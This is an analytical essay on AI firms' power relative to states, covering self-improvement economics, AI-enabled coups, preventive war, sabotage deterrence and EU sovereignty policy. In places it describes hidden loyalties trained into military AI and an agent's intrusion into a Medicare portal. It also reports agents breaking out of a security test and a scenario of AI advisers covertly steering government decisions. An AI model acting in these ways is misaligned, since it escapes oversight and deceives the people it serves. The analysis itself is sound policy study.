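*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which it calls a self-sustaining acceleration. Whether this happens depends on how much a better model improves the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how a gain in AI capability leads to further gains. A model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index makes AI research more productive, which leads to better algorithms that get more capability out of the same chips. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

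The acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain leads to at least one further point. To do that, each gain has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, one point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.34 of another, and so on. These additional gains shrink toward zero and total about 1.4 points.

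This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates besides the tripling they use. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate if the rest of their calculation stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in productivity needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
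| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, AI progress may already be able to accelerate by itself. The steady rise of Epoch's index counts against this, because such an acceleration should eventually show in the scores.

The 9% is uncertain too. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the figure at roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect of each additional point has been growing. METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a research note and says an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

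An acceleration could also be too narrow to give a firm much power. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster, while improving slowly at planning a military campaign. Some of the gains are also limited. If a training step already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights how long each round of the loop takes. Capabilities could grow without limit by a certain date only if this time shrank rapidly towards zero. If the first round took three months and each later round took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into six months. If no round could take less than a month, only three would fit. Some minimum seems likely, because experiments and training runs take time. But Cotra's argument depends only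 on a large gap, and the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system with its own goals has a reason not to build a more capable successor, because the successor might not share those goals. People have the same reason not to build machines more capable than themselves, and it hasn't stopped them. The argument also applies mainly to systems that can refuse. Anthropic's agents already work on improving Claude because the company assigns them that work.

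### Whether only the leader's AI could protect a government

Something like Cotra's third premise held for about a month in the spring of 2026, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. A government that distrusted Anthropic could then use OpenAI's model to look for the weaknesses that Anthropic's model might exploit.

With a gap of 37.5 points, a second supplier would be much less useful. It would be a little like asking GPT-4 to find the flaws GPT-6 Astra had missed or hidden.

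However, a defender does not always need the better AI. An operator can disconnect a power station's controls from the internet, and a bank can keep offline copies of its records. The government could also send police to cut the power to the large data centres that run a frontier firm's system. These data centres are hard to hide, use as much electricity as a city and often belong to another company.

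Doing so becomes much harder once the government relies on the same system. The Pentagon needed about half a year to replace Claude, even though other firms had models that could do similar work. If the firm's AI were running the country's air defences and no other system could do the job, cutting it off would leave the country exposed to foreign attack. The government would then have much more to lose than the firm, which is the weak position Hirschman described. Cotra's argument about dependence is therefore more convincing than the idea that a company could defeat a state that did not rely on its AI.

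### Three ways to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people's help. The Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper describes three ways AI could remove the need for such help.

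Military or government leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. An AI has no relatives in the crowd, so it need not hesitate to fire. Leaders of an AI project could instead build hidden loyalties into its models. A military robot might pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army deployed it. A few people inside an AI project or the government could also keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

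| Route | Who is best placed to use it | What a company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour in place of human helpers | A head of state or a general | Control of an army or a ministry |
| Hidden loyalties | Whoever trains the model | A government that installs the model in its armed forces or offices |
| Exclusive access | The firm's leaders, or officials who control the project | Time, secrecy and a way to turn its advantage into force |

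A company can replace its own staff with AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic thinks that firms of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. But replacing any number of programmers does not give a company command of soldiers. To take power through a loyal AI army, its leaders would need an accomplice who already commanded an army.

A company that trained a hidden loyalty into its AI would not need an accomplice, because the government would install the AI itself. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon has installed. That is good protection against a company that changes its mind during an operation, but not against a loyalty trained into the model before delivery. The Pentagon's classified systems use several suppliers, so one model with a hidden loyalty would not run everything. There is no public evidence that any firm has built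 such a model.

Exclusive access is the route closest to what firms already do, since they use their best models internally before anyone else can. A large advantage in hacking might also make up for a firm's lack of an army. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a firm could break into many military AI systems at once and disable them or use them in a coup. It also points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Most of those countries had weak institutions, though, and coups in mature democracies are extremely rare.

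An alliance between a company and a head of state would fill most of the gaps in the table. The head of state has legal authority and command of the armed forces, and the company has the models and the people who can alter them. Bremmer claims that technology owners now have more to gain from capturing the state than from escaping it. If he is right, such an alliance is a more realistic worry than a company acting alone.

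### Rivals stay close

The leading firms' models are very similar in quality. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led Arena's user-voted ranking, followed by those of xAI, Google and OpenAI, with 22 points between first and fourth place, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, and a 22-point gap means that users would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

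Cotra accepts that the firms are close, but argues that the same few months would matter far more if progress became much faster. However, the length of the lead matters as much as the pace. At ten times the current pace, a two-week lead would amount to just under 6 points, only about as much as a five-month lead today. A government could probably still use the second-best system to monitor the best.

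Rivals also stay close because they learn from each other. They hire each other's researchers and can study any model on the market. A firm could make this harder by keeping its best model secret, but it would give up the income from selling that model. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money to pay for computing, so they could not afford to keep a model secret for long unless investors were willing to fund something they could not see.

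### Factories and power grids set the pace

Even a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone builds it. Factories and power stations take years to build, and the leader in the example above has only a few months. Companies are also much smaller economically than large states. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, while the largest country earns about a quarter.

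AI research also has physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A firm that suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers would not have ten times as many chips to test their ideas on. Whether better ideas could make up for fewer experiments is one of the biggest unknowns, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

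*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that such bottlenecks are structural and won't disappear just because firms develop models faster. AI's slow effect on the wider economy fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Anthropic, however, considers it unlikely that shortages of energy or chips will stall progress, because it has seen no slowdown so far. Past growth is weak evidence against a future stall, since a shortage has no effect until the supply runs out.

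This objection works well against the idea that a company could secretly build an army. It works less well against hacking or hidden loyalties, which would let a company use weapons that already exist and belong to someone else. A company would have less to build itself as a state automates more of its forces.

### Staff and courts resist

A company's employees could warn the public about a plot or refuse to help with it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But employees can stop a plot only if they know about it and the company needs them.

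Both conditions become weaker as AI takes over the work. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action by agents on its main internal platform, and that in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Automated monitoring is probably the only practical way to supervise 30,000 agents, but it means that whoever controls the software largely decides what the staff see.

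Courts can order a company to hand over records or stop an activity, but they are slow. The California court ruled almost six months after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, about twice the three-month lead in the earlier example. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but someone first has to bring them evidence. Courts also rely on banks, landlords and the police to carry out their orders. This works while they obey the court and not the company, but it would become a problem if the police depended on the company's AI.

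### A government would take control first

One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thinks the government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by one. The president would then have a large say in what the models value and when companies release them. The June directive against Anthropic, which needed no court order, supports Linch's view, and the government could also have invoked the Defense Production Act.

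The government would still have to notice in time, and much of the relevant progress would happen inside the company before it released anything. OpenAI took 54 days to record its own agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, and a government that relied on a company to report such incidents would learn of them even later. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', which would help if the evaluators were free to alert officials.

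Officials would also have to be willing to act. In September President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary. But three months earlier his administration had shut down Anthropic's newest models, so a government that opposes regulating the industry may still act suddenly against one firm.

Taking formal control of a company does not guarantee control of its AI. 80,000 Hours describes an invented case in which the US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Over several years, the advisers steer decisions in Apex's favour in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. The scenario depends on officials never seeking independent advice, but the difficulty it illustrates is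 real because the government relies on AI firms for expertise.

If the government did gain real control of the company, the company would no longer threaten it, but whoever ran the government would now hold the same power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a head of state with such power as dangerous as a company executive. Cotra's main proposals are that firms sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law. Both are aimed at companies, and a president who controlled a nationalised lab could ignore them. Foreign governments would also have little reason to be reassured, since a rival state would hold the lead they had feared in private hands.

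## Why rival states might act against a leading private firm

A government that sees a foreign AI firm pulling ahead may expect to be weaker next year than it is today. If it would ever use force to stop the firm, it would do better to act now than later. The firm's home government can promise never to abuse the lead, but the rival may be unable to rely on that promise.

### A promise nobody can enforce

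War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would almost always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that when power is shifting, both the rising state and the declining one would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

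Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Suppose two states divide benefits such as territory and trade year after year. B is the value today of all those benefits, and δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and the declining state could each secure by fighting in year t. Bargaining breaks down if

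δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how fast the rising state is gaining strength, and the right side measures the losses the two states would avoid by not fighting. If the left side is larger, the rising state can't credibly promise enough to keep the declining state from attacking, so the declining state attacks while it still can.

In an invented example, the benefits are worth 1 unit a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so they are worth 10 units in total today. Each state has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the benefits. Either state can therefore secure 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units by fighting now. The declining state expects an AI lead to raise its rival's chance of winning to 90% next year. The rival could then secure 7.2 units by fighting and would accept nothing less, leaving the declining state at most 2.8. Even if the declining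 state got everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2.8, or about 3.5 units, which is less than the 4 it could secure by attacking now.

War is not worthwhile if the lead would raise the rival's chance to only 60%, or if the shift is large but war would destroy 40% of the benefits.

| | Large shift | Small shift | Large shift, costlier war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning next year | 90% | 60% | 90% |
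| Share of benefits that war destroys | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Rival's gain in strength (left side) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| What peace saves (right side) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Value of attacking now | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Value of waiting, at best | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Does attacking pay? | Yes | No | No |

For states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, Powell's condition for war becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. A war that destroys half or more of them can never meet this condition, because Δ cannot exceed 1. That ought to rule out attacks that risk nuclear war. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a government that feared for its country's survival might think the risk worth taking.

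Doubt about the lead also makes an attack less attractive. In the large-shift example, the declining state should attack only if it is more than 83% sure that the shift will come. If war destroyed only 10% of the benefits, 45% would be enough. Sabotaging a data centre would destroy far less than that, but it might only delay the shift, whereas war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently.

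Estimates of how likely such a shift is vary widely. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers a country that alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. It gives that country a more than 50% chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way against everyone else. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. A government may fear such an advantage without knowing whether it is possible, but the uncertainty gives it a reason to wait before acting.

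### When the lead belongs to a company

In Powell's model, each state knows whose strength is growing. A private firm's lead makes this harder to judge. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. Their view was understandable. In 2026 the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic while the National Security Agency was using its newest model, so an analyst in Beijing could have cited the same company as proof that American firms are independent or that they are an arm of the state.

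The home government may not know what the firm has either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but can't show which programs it is running. The problem will get worse as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. Washington could therefore assure Beijing in good faith that no American firm was close to a breakthrough and be wrong, so Beijing would have reason to doubt the assurance even if it believed Washington was being honest.

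A promise by either the firm or its government would bind only the one that made it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use the technology of eight other companies. A rival state reassured by Anthropic's refusal would have gained nothing. The government has more power over the firm than the reverse, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but to keep a promise to hold back every American developer, officials would have to monitor all of them constantly.

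Politics inside the rival state can make conflict more likely. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war if winning would strengthen its hold on power, even when the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement. Leaders whose public blamed them for letting a foreign company get ahead might be in that position.

The company's data centres may also be in a third country. A state that attacked an American firm's data centre in the Gulf would be attacking the host country's territory and disrupting local banks and shops, as drone strikes did in March 2026. The attacker might expect, perhaps wrongly, a milder American response than to a strike on US soil. But the host government can order the data centre closed, so a worried rival could negotiate with it as well as with Washington.

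Private ownership can also reassure rival states. A company publishes test results to attract customers, and anyone who buys access can test the product, whereas a military laboratory hides what it can do. A foreign state that can use the same model also falls less far behind. The company could lose sales if its government used the model to threaten the company's customers.

Selling access to AI models can reassure only the countries allowed to buy it, so selling to France does little to calm China. The models must also be on sale. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and the June order stopped foreign access to that model's successor in one evening.

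Inspectors could look at unreleased models too, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A rival government would probably want a say in choosing these evaluators rather than leaving the choice to the company. Accurate information can also increase the danger. In Powell's account, Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims and went to war in 1939 because it concluded that it could not satisfy him. Inspections are meant to prevent an attack, but if they showed that a firm was about to leap ahead, a rival government might attack sooner.

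### Stealing the model

A rival state can narrow the gap without violence by copying the leading firm's model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the trained model without paying to train it.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights by the attackers each should usually stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional hackers making a modest effort, and Level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking services, and Level 5 most top-priority operations by the best of those services. A model that threatened to upset the balance of power would surely be a top priority, so anything below Level 5 would be inadequate.

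Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and say that well-resourced states can get at the companies' information. They cite no security tests, and they are defending a strategy that works only if AI projects are vulnerable. In later lapses, a small group gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview on the day of its launch, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face. However, using a model without permission is far easier than copying its weights, and containing an agent is a different problem from keeping out spies. These incidents are a reason to doubt the companies' controls, but they don't show which of RAND's security levels any company has reached.

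Stealing a model would not make the two sides equal. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could run far fewer copies of a stolen model than its American developer could. The developer would also be training its next model.

Strong security at a leading firm could make a rival state more willing to go to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. The danger may be small, because a war between nuclear powers would probably be too destructive to be worthwhile under Powell's model. But perfect security would still remove one of the rival's less violent options.

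### Racing and bargaining

A state that can catch up has little reason to attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads disappear within months, and cites figures from early 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese systems lag by an average of seven months, which suggests that China has stayed close but has not caught up.

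Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that leads are short-lived, and that a lead of only months does not justify a permanent loss of oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that past leads are a bad guide to future ones, because AI that does research without people could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, racing is also dangerous for the country that is behind, because its progress alarms the leader and both countries have less time to test what they build.

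Powell's problem can make negotiation fail. In the large-shift example, the declining state would attack even if the rising state handed over everything this year. But the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning rose from 50% to 90% in four yearly steps of ten points, a settlement could be worth as much as 5.3 units to the declining state, compared with 4 for attacking. An agreement to slow down could therefore prevent a war even if the leader ended up just as strong. Postponing a sudden jump would not work, because the declining state would attack just before it came.

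For AI, a slower shift would require several competing companies to slow their work. A government can offer that in a negotiation only if it can make all of them comply.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that rival powers keep the peace by threatening to disable any project that might give one of them control of superintelligence. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the summary in Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the means would include cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Each government would expect its own project to be disabled, so none would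 try to build superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that, by default, rival states may threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. They would fear both that a rival would gain an advantage and that it would lose control of its AI. They could start with cyberattacks, then corrupt a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that stability also requires clear procedures for escalation, transparent AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities.

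A company may be easier to deter than a state. Few investors would want to fund a $35 billion data centre that a foreign military had threatened to disable. But if the home government guaranteed the investment or posted soldiers at the site, the project would look more like the state programme that the rival feared.

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may misjudge this progress, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that their proposal would reduce it through inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a more ambitious system might work. Chips would contain a processor that could prove what they had been used for. An international body would oversee their production,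 keep a register of chips and data centres, and examine a random sample of finished devices, while intelligence agencies searched for secret sites.

If the inspectors examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. They would almost certainly catch a batch of 100,000, but would miss a batch of 100 about nine times in ten. Such inspection is therefore suited to frontier training, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It would take years to set up, and the owners who would have to register their chips are mostly private companies.

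The threshold Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind is AI research carried out entirely by AI, and counting chips would not show a rival how close a firm was to it. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of that work from its internal messages and records, which a foreign intelligence service would have to steal or persuade someone to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a few spies inside a company would give a rival a decent picture of its progress.

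The threshold is also disputed. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has no equivalent. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues that successful deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond when someone crosses it, and that the MAIM proposal in its current form does not meet these conditions.

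Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though no one has tested the exact threshold. The comparison isn't close, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas AI takes over research gradually, and the firm itself may not be able to tell when human contributions stopped mattering.

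David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, also worries that once AI does all the research, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if the time were shorter. An earlier threshold would give rivals more time to respond, but it would also permit an attack on a firm that was still far from building anything dangerous.

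The risk of escalation seems the most serious objection to threatening sabotage. Analysts at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, argue that a state might attack too soon because of poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter, since a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That may be true, but by the time a state learns its rival's intentions this way, the two are already close to conflict.

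A firm needs strong defences against thieves, but Hendrycks and Khoja advise against defending AI projects so heavily that others see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence, unlike racing, would slow both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

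Powell's analysis of surprise attacks suggests that the vulnerability of data centres, which is supposed to keep both sides cautious, could also give each a reason to strike first. Suppose each state has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if the other does, and war destroys 20% of the benefits. The 30-point advantage of going first is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the benefits, more than the 0.2 that war destroys, so no division of the benefits can remove both states' reason to attack. Nuclear powers avoid this problem by hiding submarines and other weapons that would survive a first strike. A large data centre can't be hidden, and a state that disabled its rival's data centres first could keep its own running and race ahead.

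Sabotage would also hurt people outside the contest. An attack on a shared data centre could stop hospitals and banks abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. But big computer systems also fail by themselves. During a crisis, a firm with an unexplained breakdown and a government that wanted someone to blame might mistake a software fault for sabotage.

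Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Cold War proxy conflicts stayed contained because the great powers communicated directly, had hours in which to decide, recognised nuclear red lines and kept some distance from the forces they backed. A contest over AI has no agreed red lines, and the US-China channel on AI is barely working. Private ownership might provide some of that distance, because two governments that want to avoid a war can agree to treat an incident as a company's mistake.

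### How a government could make the lead less threatening

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could instead convince its rivals that it would never use an AI lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". The reassurance need not be complete. Suppose the declining state in the large-shift example is 95% sure that the lead will come and 95% sure that the leader would exploit it. The combined chance is about 90%, so the declining state does better to attack. If the leader could lower the second figure to 85%, the combined chance would be about 81%, and the declining state would do better to wait.

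A public pledge may not achieve even that, because it is easy to make. Patell and Guest show that a pledge binds an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Spending money in advance doesn't help, because a government that planned to attack later would also pay to be left alone until then. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has overwhelming power.

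A more speculative suggestion is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. If domination were worth $1 trillion, almost thirty data centres like Anthropic's in Indiana would have to be at risk to match that gain. The host would also have to be willing to act against a superpower, perhaps within minutes. American firms already have data centres abroad, so the idea is less strange for private companies than for an army, but the government would have to persuade them to build where American protection was weakest.

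The government could also ask firms to require respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. A rival could read the specification, but would struggle to check that the model followed it or that nobody had made a copy without the restriction. American policy moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when a directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limited the government's use of their models.

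Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Congress could also bar the Pentagon from limiting briefings on secret weapons developed with AI to a few senior members and staff of the defence and intelligence committees. But a rival might conclude that the United States was passing such rules because the weapons were nearly ready.

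Other ideas for reassuring a rival depend on technology that does not exist yet, such as weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest think it is hard to reassure a rival that is certain both that it is behind and that the leader has bad intentions. Most governments will be less certain, and a government that expects to catch up needs the leader to show restraint only until then.

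## Ways to limit private power, and what each costs

A government that does not want to rely on a foreign firm's restraint can try to depend less on the firm. This idea gained support quickly after the US order of June 2026 took Anthropic's newest models offline. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports calls from French, German and Finnish politicians for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another country's permission. Sovereign AI is expensive, though, and several other remedies would leave the dependence in place but limit how a firm can exploit it.

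### Public money for computing

The EU published its plan nine days before the order. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with plans for open-source software and for AI in the energy sector.

The headline figure is €422 billion ($490 billion) over about a decade. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks this down into €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of these amounts are "mobilisation" targets, so they include private money the Commission hopes to attract.

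The best-defined project is a call for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train advanced models. The planned funding is about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Governments would not own the sites, but the EU and 18 member states would jointly buy computing time from them (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). This would give investors a guaranteed customer.

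Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Member states should match it, and the rest depends on an EU budget they have not yet agreed on. The table converts the sums at the rate in the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

| Spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
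| Firm EU money for the gigafactories | $1.1 billion |
| All planned public money for the gigafactories | $11.4 billion |
| All seven gigafactories, with private money | $34 billion |
| One data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana | $35 billion |
| Whole sovereignty package, average per year | $49 billion |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026 | $50 billion |

OpenAI spends the EU's firm commitment in about eight days.

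The call requires at least 75,000 advanced chips at each of four medium-sized sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones, or 600,000 in all. If each chip did the work of two or three of Nvidia's older H100s, the seven sites together would have roughly as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Construction is not due to start until 2027, and by then OpenAI will probably have far more.

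Bidders have been slow to apply. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on 22 October that nobody had applied, three weeks before the original deadline. Consortia often apply at the last moment, so that alone means little. But the organisers have since given the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 because member states needed time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the large sites now have until 30 December.

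The chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. Buying chips creates less dependence than renting a model, because a chip already in Spain would keep working if Washington banned further sales.

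*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new digital certificate. Belfield presents them as a way to discourage smuggling, but they would also let whoever issues the certificates shut down a European data centre by withholding them.

### Rules for government clouds

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort the cloud services that European governments buy into four levels of sovereignty. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026) gives the main requirements and the share of government data that the European Commission expects at each level. Level 1, with 70% of the data, requires European data centres. Level 2, with 20%, requires that no non-EU state can shut the service down remotely. Level 3, with 9%, requires European ownership, control and staff. Level 4, the strictest, would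 cover roughly the last 1%.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that American companies would struggle to reach level 3 because of US law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. They could still compete for about 90% of the work.

The June order shows the weakness of level 1. Hosting Anthropic's models in a Frankfurt data centre would not have kept them running, because the company that controlled them had to obey the US government. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argues that the bill treats dependence as a matter of information security and is likely to preserve the status quo.

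The European Parliament may toughen the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The two members leading its work on the bill warned of "sovereignty washing" in November and want common EU standards with accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their draft would also require private companies in critical sectors to assess whether their most important services need level 2 or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The bill is still far from law, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

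Stricter rules mean fewer suppliers, and a ministry that leaves a large American cloud may have more downtime. Stricter rules also risk a dispute with the US government. Companies, mostly from outside the EU, already call the bill discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, thinks American pressure has led the Commission to weaken its plans.

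Europe may not need to match the leading firms. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. She wants to use Europe's industrial data to build specialised models. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller models that need less electricity. They are probably right about most work, with cyber defence the main exception.

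Countries could also share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that such "middle powers" are late in seeking influence that private firms already have. Even so, they can still buy the backup they lacked in June.

### Open weights as policy

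A government can get a backup much more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model, because it has to pay for machines to run the model but not for the training. Nobody can take the model back. The EU's €2 billion for open-source software, spread over seven years, comes to less than €300 million a year.

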